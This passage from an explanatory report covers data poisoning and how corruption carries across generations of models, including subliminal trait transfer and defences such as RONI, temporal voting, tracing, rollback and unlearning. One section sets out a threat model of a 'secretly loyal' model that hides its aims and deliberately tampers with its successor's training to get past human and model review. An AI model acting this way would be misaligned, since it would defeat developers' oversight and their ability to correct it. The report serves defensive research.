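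This may be why most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different base models failed. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes later work in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

Nief and colleagues think the whole effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of additional parameters, and it disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. Even with LoRA, the effect appeared only with certain numbers of additional parameters, which varied by animal, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. If they are right, subliminal learning matters more for customised copies of a model than for a new generation trained in full. Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training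 method isn't public, so it isn't clear whether those results also depended on LoRA.

### Ten generations of owls

If the student in the two-parameter example trains a third model, a + b is still 1, and the third model also ends up with a at 0.5. The trait halves once and then stays the same. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in a real model over ten generations.

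In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls, then had the resulting model continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then generated the numbers used to train the next copy. They ran three such lineages and asked every model 20 questions about its choice of animal, three times each.

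The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. The carry-over factor, which is each generation's rate divided by the previous one's, was 0.56 for the first step, then averaged 0.86 up to the fifth generation and 0.93 from there to the tenth. The factor stayed below 1, so the corruption didn't compound, but it faded more and more slowly. Vo and colleagues can't say whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

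They also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's toward the teachers'. The tenth generation kept about 58% of the teacher's shift. Extending the trend would leave 45% in the hundredth, though that estimate rests on only ten generations.

The internal measure also detected the trait when the students' answers didn't show it. All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the internal shift remained. Adding one student's internal shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers across the three lineages. An auditor who tested the students only without the default prompt would have estimated ρ as zero.

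These rates may be higher than usual because Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers for producing many usable number sequences. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random starting point, the share of usable sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In one lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, and too few sequences survived the filter for the trait to pass on.

### Traits that anyone can read

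Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that are obvious in the text, such as flattery, hopelessness and contempt for people, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They trained a model on examples of one trait, had it answer questions, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated this, in some runs for 20 cycles. Another model scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

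Most traits held steady or faded. In a version where the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also easy to disrupt. Superstitious optimism increased when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. When the first model trained on 26 examples instead, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made traits more stable but didn't make them grow. When a trait grew, the writing usually deteriorated, in one case into rows of lucky emojis.

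In one arrangement, superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone grew reliably over repeated training cycles, and became extreme in some runs. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, marking the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, and continued each cycle from the previous model instead of a fresh copy.

The trait's growth over repeated cycles is the clearest sign of compounding in these experiments. If the latest model were identical to the original, the better and worse answers wouldn't differ consistently, and training would have nothing to strengthen. The training signal in each cycle therefore comes from the trait already present. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. But the scores have a ceiling, and Roe and colleagues don't estimate a carry-over factor. They also built the preference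 for newer answers into the training, on the assumption that users consistently favour newer models.

| Planted behaviour | How each model trains | Generations | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison (Liang and colleagues) | On the previous model's answers | 5 | Dropped sharply after the first |
| Inserted poison (Liang and colleagues) | On the previous model's answers | 5 | Stable, sometimes rising |
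| Preference for owls (Vo and colleagues) | Fresh copy, on numbers only | 10 | Fell, more slowly each time |
| Visible traits (Roe and colleagues) | Fresh copy, on the previous model's answers | Up to 20 | Mostly steady or falling |
| Visible traits (Roe and colleagues) | Same model continued, preferring its own answers | At least 4 | Often grew, in some runs to an extreme |

Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

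### A model that works on its successor

In all of these experiments, the corrupted model only answers prompts, and any corruption it passes on is a side effect. Banerjee and Aarne consider models that might pass on a corruption deliberately. They say a model has a "secret loyalty" if it schemes on an attacker's behalf in many situations, without needing a trigger. They think states are the most likely attackers, but also warn about executives of AI companies, who can often override security controls.

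Their report describes two ways a corruption could reach the next model. A compromised model could pass on its loyalty through the synthetic data it writes. A model could also tamper with its successor's training, for instance while working as a coding or research assistant at the company that built it. They raise the second way for models that develop unwanted goals by accident, but a model with a planted loyalty would have the same opportunity to tamper and a similar reason to do so.

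| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants a backdoor through training data | Demonstrated in experiments, and reported once for a released model |
| An attacker plants a loyalty that needs no trigger | Projected; Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web text is precise enough |
| A model hides its aims from its developers | Observed in experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite |
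| A trait passes through synthetic data | Demonstrated for simple traits, which mostly hold steady or fade |
| A model deliberately corrupts its successor's training | Projected |
| The successor does the same to the next model | Projected |

Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time were not aware enough of their situation, intelligent enough or independent enough to scheme for an attacker, but might soon be. Models' access to AI research and development is growing quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, although it relied on its own models for the ratings. The figure indicates how much opportunity Claude would have to act on a hidden aim, not whether it has one.

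A passive trait with a carry-over factor (ρ) of 0.9 falls to about a third of its strength in ten generations. A model that deliberately tampered with its successor's training to make it loyal could instead restore the loyalty to full strength each time. This would be lock-in, with ρ at about 1. But each attempt could fail. If the tampering worked 90% of the time, the loyalty would have only a 35% chance of reaching the tenth successor, and after one failure it would be gone unless the attacker planted it again.

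The loyalty could still spread to a growing number of models. If each compromised model helps train two others and independently has a 60% chance of corrupting each, the average number of compromised models grows by 20% a generation. Even so, the loyalty has a 44% chance of dying out, most likely in the first few generations.

### Would it survive in practice?

A real successor learns from many sources rather than one predecessor. In the two-parameter example, if half of the student's number data comes from a clean model, a + b settles at half its previous value, and each later generation with the same mixture halves the trait again. Vo and colleagues point out that nobody has tested how mixing sources affects subliminal traits, which might fade, interfere with one another or reinforce one another. Mixing protects less against backdoors, which depend more on the number of poisoned examples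 than on their share of the data. It doesn't help if the other sources are models with the same corruption.

Changing the architecture or base model should block most subliminal learning through numbers. But developers often release several versions built on one base, so the student may start from the same parameters as the teacher. Planted sentences like those Liang and colleagues used don't require a shared base, because any model trained on the text can learn them. A model deliberately tampering with training data could also write explicit examples for a successor of any design.

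Explicit examples are easier for people to notice, though. Somebody who read a few dozen of the infected answers in Liang and colleagues' experiment would probably notice the same odd sentence recurring. A reader would find nothing suspicious in number sequences, and Banerjee and Aarne describe poison that is almost as hard to see in ordinary text. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what the corrupted behaviour looked like. An outside attacker would struggle to get such examples into a company's private training data. A model that already helps to prepare that data would not, but it would have to get its changes past the people who review code and datasets, and past any other models that check its work.

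The argument's central step could be tested on a small scale. Researchers could plant a harmless loyalty in a model, let the model help prepare its successor's training under normal review, and measure the loyalty in the successor. They could repeat this for at least three generations and compare the results with a clean lineage. Banerjee and Aarne cite no experiment of this kind, and the multi-generation studies do not let the model choose what its successor learns.

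## Detecting slow corruption and stopping its growth

The argument that a small compromise grows into a large failure also depends on no check removing the corruption in time. Most operators check each new model before deploying it, often by confirming that it is about as good as the last one, but this comparison is poor at catching slow corruption.

### Comparing with the first model

Suppose the mail provider tests each week's filter on 10,000 fresh messages whose correct labels it knows. A clean filter gets 5% of them wrong, and an attack raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points a week. A measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 0.31 points, about three times the weekly rise. For one week's rise to equal three standard errors, the provider would need about 855,000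 test messages every week.

After twenty weeks, the error has reached 7%, two points above the first filter's. That difference is about six standard errors, which chance almost never produces. The rise passes three standard errors in about the tenth week, even though each filter may have looked fine when compared with the previous week's.

The choice of baseline matters more if the corruption compounds. If it starts at 0.1 points with a carry-over factor ρ of 1.2, the gap from the first filter passes three standard errors in week 13, when the corruption is 1.1 points. The gap from the previous week's filter doesn't do so until week 25, when the corruption is 9.5 points.

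The provider can reduce the noise by keeping a copy of the first filter and running both filters on the same messages. If they disagree about only 1% of the messages, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.1 points.

All of this requires trusted reference data, a verified set of examples that the attacker can't tamper with. If the provider took its test messages from the same user-marked mail as its training messages, the attacker's false marks would be in both. A corrupted filter would then score well because its outputs matched the false marks.

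### What a good score can hide

A targeted attack, such as one that lets through only watch advertisements, barely changes the average, so even a comparison with the first filter can miss it. The provider can add a test for each kind of spam it worries about, but it can't write a test for a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

Reference data also goes out of date. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, studied 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months. Most of the site's 41 categories were active in only some of those months, so a reference set from the first year would have left out much of what a later classifier had to handle. Adding new verified headlines fills that gap, but the first model was not trained on the new subjects and does worse on them, so it is no longer a fair baseline.

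Corruption means the difference between a model and what it would have been if trained on clean data, so the ideal comparison is with a model of the same design that the operator keeps up to date using only verified data. A mail provider could afford to have people check enough messages for this, but checking enough text for a large language model would be enormously expensive.

Some poison does its damage only after the tests. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, alter training images so that the resulting model is as accurate as usual on ordinary validation images but very sensitive to small disturbances. If l is the loss at an image x and h is a small disturbance, the rise in loss is at most

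∇l(x)·h + (σ/2)·|h|²

where σ is the greatest curvature of the loss around x. For an image the model handles well, the first term is close to zero, so the curvature sets the limit. A disturbance of size 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.01 if σ is 2, and by up to 1 if σ is 200. The poison keeps the loss low at the image itself and makes it curve steeply nearby.

When He and colleagues added random noise to one image 1,000 times, the loss mostly changed by 0 to 2 for the clean model and by 0 to 8 for the poisoned model. Fog or rain could have a similar effect on a car's vision system. The attacker needs access to the entire training set, which few outsiders have. The experiments cover only image classification. An operator could check for this kind of corruption by testing noisy copies of the reference images alongside the originals.

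### Keeping poison out of the training set

Defences can reduce the fresh injection d in the recurrence, lower the carry-over factor ρ, or reset the existing corruption e.

Record-keeping helps with d. A provenance record lists where each example came from, when it arrived and who supplied it. A signed snapshot is a fixed copy of a dataset with a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if anyone changes the copy. A signed snapshot would expose an image that someone swapped after buying an expired domain, but not a false Wikipedia edit that was already on the page when the developer took the snapshot.

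Provenance records also let the provider limit how much each contributor adds to the training set. If the provider uses at most 20 messages a week from any account, an attacker who marks 1,000 messages from one account gets only 20 into the training set and would need 50 accounts to get all 1,000 in. Wang and Feizi point out that one attacker can pose as many users, so the limit makes an attack harder but doesn't cap its size. The limit also discards honest marks from the most active users.

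Another approach is to test each example's effect on the model. The screening rule that Barreno and colleagues tried on clean mail is called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), and Nelson describes it in detail. To judge a message, he trained one small filter with it and one without it, then tested both on messages with known labels. He repeated this with three random sets of 100 training and 100 test messages. He rejected the message if its effect on accuracy was more than three standard deviations below the median effect of ordinary messages.

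He tested RONI against two attacks that get legitimate mail blocked. A dictionary attack sends spam containing a huge vocabulary, and a focused attack sends spam containing words from one message the victim is expecting. In each case, the attack messages made up 1% of the training set.

| Attack | Attack messages rejected | Legitimate mail delivered without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, every possible word | All | 4.6% | 95% |
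| Dictionary, common words from online forums | All | 47% | 95% |
| Focused, attacker guesses 10% of the words | 7% | 78% of targets | 79% of targets |
| Focused, attacker guesses every word | 25% | 0% of targets | 21% of targets |

RONI works well against the dictionary attacks because they harm nearly all mail, including the quiz messages. A focused attack is harder to catch because it harms one message, which may resemble nothing in the quiz. The pseudospam attack, an integrity attack, should be similarly hard to catch. Nelson found that when its messages made up about 1% of the training set, the share of the attacker's later spam that the filter failed to label as spam rose from about 10% to more than 80%, with little effect on other mail.

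Slow corruption can get past RONI in two other ways. RONI tests messages one at a time, so an attacker can send many messages that each do too little harm to be rejected. It also draws its quiz messages from the existing training set. If that set already contains poison, new poison can seem less harmful than it is, so the provider would do better to draw the quiz messages from trusted reference data.

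RONI discards about 3% of clean mail and needs at least three extra training runs per message, or 300,000 for a week's 100,000 messages. That many runs is feasible for small spam filters but not for models that take days to train.

Developers of large image models have to screen billions of pictures, so many now let one model choose the training data for another. For example, the developers of the image model DINOv2 started with about 1.2 billion pictures from the web and automatically selected 142 million, mainly for their similarity to a smaller trusted collection. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) add a check after this kind of selection. An existing model, ImageBind, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to decide whether someone has poisoned the picture.

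Gupta and Passerone tested twenty versions of their classifier on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack, and the version based on a support vector machine did best. It also did well on two datasets that differed from its training data. However, the classifier learns from examples of known attacks. They plan to deal with new attacks by adding new detectors, but nobody can build a detector for an attack until someone discovers it.

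### Voting among models

Certified defences come with a proof that an attack below a certain size can't change a particular decision. Many of them rely on voting. Suppose the provider splits its training messages into 50 parts, trains a filter on each, and follows the majority. As long as a message's content alone determines which part it goes into, one added message can affect only one filter. If 35 filters vote "spam" and 15 vote "legitimate", nine poisoned messages can at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24. The drawback is that each filter learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

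Wang and Feizi note that defences of all kinds often tolerate poison in at most 0.1% of the dataset, and that an attacker who posts to the open web can easily exceed this. They therefore limit the attack's timing instead of its size. An attacker may post as much as he likes but can't date his posts before he started or after he stopped. They define an attack's earliness as how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration as the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

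Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model a month on the latest n months of data and lets the latest k models vote. An attack that began within the last τ months can have affected only the last τ models. Ties aside, and for τ no greater than k, it can't have changed the winning label y to another label y′ if

(votes for y from older models) ≥ (votes for y′ from older models) + τ

Suppose there are 24 models, 20 vote "politics", and the four oldest vote "world news". If the attack began within the last eight months, the 16 older models split 12 to 4, and the 12 votes are just enough to outweigh the 4 plus the votes of the 8 newer models. If all 24 models agree, the guarantee covers attacks that began up to 12 months ago.

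Wang and Feizi tested this on the headlines with 24 models, each trained on a single month. For a sizeable share of headlines, the decision was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier. For attacks of limited duration, the figure was lower, at 6 to 9 months, because the attack could have happened at any time and the attacker can choose the months in which the poison would change the most votes.

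The defence adds little training compute, since the operator trains one new model a month anyway. Making 24 predictions instead of one takes more compute, but the increase is much smaller if the models share most of their network. After a suspicious decision, the operator can also apply the formula to the votes to work out how early an attack must have started to cause it.

One poisoned month controls one vote in 24, and that vote is dropped after two years. But the guarantee fails once an attacker has been active for more than a year, because over half of the voting models have then trained on his data. The guarantee also assumes that the poisoning stops when the attacker does. In a system that labels or selects its own training data, wrong decisions can add corrupted examples long after he has left. Decisions covered by the guarantee don't contribute to this, because the attack can't change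 them, but all other decisions still can.

### Adapting to real change

Most of these defences make the system rely less on new data, so it adapts more slowly to real changes. Wang and Feizi showed this effect on the headlines by training a single classifier on either the latest month or the latest twelve months and testing it on the following month.

| Category | Accuracy, trained on the latest month | Accuracy, trained on the latest 12 months |
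|---|---|---|
| World News | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |
| All categories | 54.1% | 53.2% |

Training on old data cut accuracy on world news by more than half, while travel and college headlines benefited from the extra examples. Overall accuracy hardly changed. An operator deciding how much history to keep therefore needs to check each category separately, and may want to keep more for some than for others.

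Slow learning also protects less than it seems to, because it makes each shift smaller but longer-lasting. Suppose a model gives weight w to each week's data and 1 − w to what it has already learned. If an attacker shifts one week's data by one unit, the model shifts by w, and that shift is then multiplied by 1 − w each week. With w at 0.5, the model moves by 0.5 and almost fully recovers within six weeks. With w at 0.05, it moves by only 0.05 but keeps more than three-quarters of that shift after five weeks. Summed over all weeks, the displacement is one unit in both cases. If the attacker shifts every week's data by the same amount, both models also end up equally far off.

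Slow learning lowers the peak, which helps if harm begins only above some threshold, and it gives the operator more time to notice. But the slower model takes about 14 weeks to absorb half of a real change, compared with one week for the faster model.

Other defences can also keep a model from adapting to real change. Nelson warns that RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of a new type of spam because they look unlike earlier spam and more like some legitimate mail. Halting updates when false alarms rise protects a centroid detector, but it also stops the detector from learning when its traffic has really changed. Retained real data can keep planted content from taking over an image generator, but it also ties the generator to how the world looked when the data was collected.

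Provenance records can ease the conflict. A real change in people's mail usually reaches many long-standing users within days, while an attacker's messages tend to come from a few accounts or many new ones. The provider could learn quickly from patterns that established users confirm independently, and hold the rest for human review. An attacker would have to maintain convincing accounts for months. Some honest changes also start with a handful of people, and the filter would learn those late.

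### Tracing an attack to its source

An operator who knows that a model is corrupt needs to find the training examples responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from an attack that has already succeeded. It sorts the training examples into clusters, discards the clusters that don't contribute to the attack, and repeats this to isolate the poison. Across the attacks tested, more than 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The method also remained effective against four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

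At those rates, an investigation into 1,000 poisoned examples would find about 968 of them and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. The 32 it missed may be harmless. But if the same rates applied to a language model's training text and an attacker had planted 10,000 documents, about 320 would remain. Souly and colleagues found that 250 can be enough for a simple backdoor.

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model on their own data and send the operator only the resulting changes to the model, so the operator has no central archive of training data to search. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, instead trace the attack to the malicious participants. They also confirm in experiments that defences during training often have limited effect when participants' data differs a lot or when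 many participants are malicious.

Tracing starts from a known failure, so it can't give early warning of slow corruption. It may still keep the attacker from adding more poisoned data, if the operator can block the accounts or sites that supplied it.

### Going back to a clean model

The simplest way to reset e is to restore an earlier copy of the model, but with slow corruption the last clean copy may be old. In the compounding example, the provider notices the problem in week 13, and only the filter from before the attack is clean. Restoring that filter loses thirteen weeks of learning about new spam, and retraining it on the mail from those weeks brings the corruption back unless someone removes the poison first.

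How much corruption should trigger a rollback is a matter of judgement. With a threshold of two standard errors, about 2% of tests on a clean filter would give a false alarm, roughly one a year with weekly retraining. Three standard errors would make false alarms very rare but delay the response to a real attack. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes ways to reduce the risks and explains the limitations of widely used ones, but its guidance is voluntary. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends so much on the organisation and the application.

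Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples completely removes their direct influence. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that this fails if the operator has identified only some of the poisoned examples, because the rest can plant the backdoor again.

Feedback also makes the corruption harder to remove. While the watch advertisements were getting through, the provider may have stored thousands of them as legitimate mail because nobody marked them. These messages weren't part of the attacker's original poison, so deleting that batch leaves them in the archive. To remove them, the provider has to know which version of the filter delivered each message and discard or recheck everything that the corrupted versions influenced. Adding the version number to a provenance record takes almost no effort, but the provider has to start recording it before the attack.

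### Making a model forget

Retraining a large model can cost so much that developers look for shortcuts. One is machine unlearning, which aims to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Researchers developed it largely for privacy law, which can require a company to delete someone's data on request.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight leading unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by giving each method the complete list of poisoned examples, and allowed a fairly large amount of computing. None of the methods could undo every kind of attack tested, and a method's success depended on the task. They concluded that unlearning currently offers "limited benefit over retraining".

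One of their attacks can also be used to test whether unlearning has worked. They add random noise to some training examples and record it. After training, they measure how closely each example's noise lines up with the direction in which the model's loss rises most steeply at the clean version of that example. The suitably scaled result averages zero for a model that never saw the noise and above zero for one that trained on it. If unlearning has succeeded, the average returns to zero. This test needs a single training run, whereas earlier ones could require training hundreds of comparison models. An operator could plant harmless noise in its own data to check that its deletion procedure works before relying on it.

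Later results are also mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 after flipping the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 images. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000, and results varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack. When only part of the poison is known, Schoepf and Foster's method does less damage to the rest of the model than an earlier technique, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

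Partial removal can still be useful, depending on how the corruption grows. If ρ is 1.2 and unlearning removes 90% of a corruption of 1.1 points, the remaining 0.11 points grow back to 1.1 in about thirteen cycles. The provider could limit the corruption by repeating the unlearning every three months. If it could remove a little more than a sixth of the corruption in every cycle, the effective ρ would fall below 1 and the growth would stop.

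Offering to delete data gives attackers new options, though. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that users can submit data that makes later deletion requests much slower to carry out, which uses up the operator's computing resources. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves almost normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the examples that hide the poison, and the attack takes effect once the operator complies. Operators should therefore repeat their reference tests after every batch of deletions, as they would after adding data.
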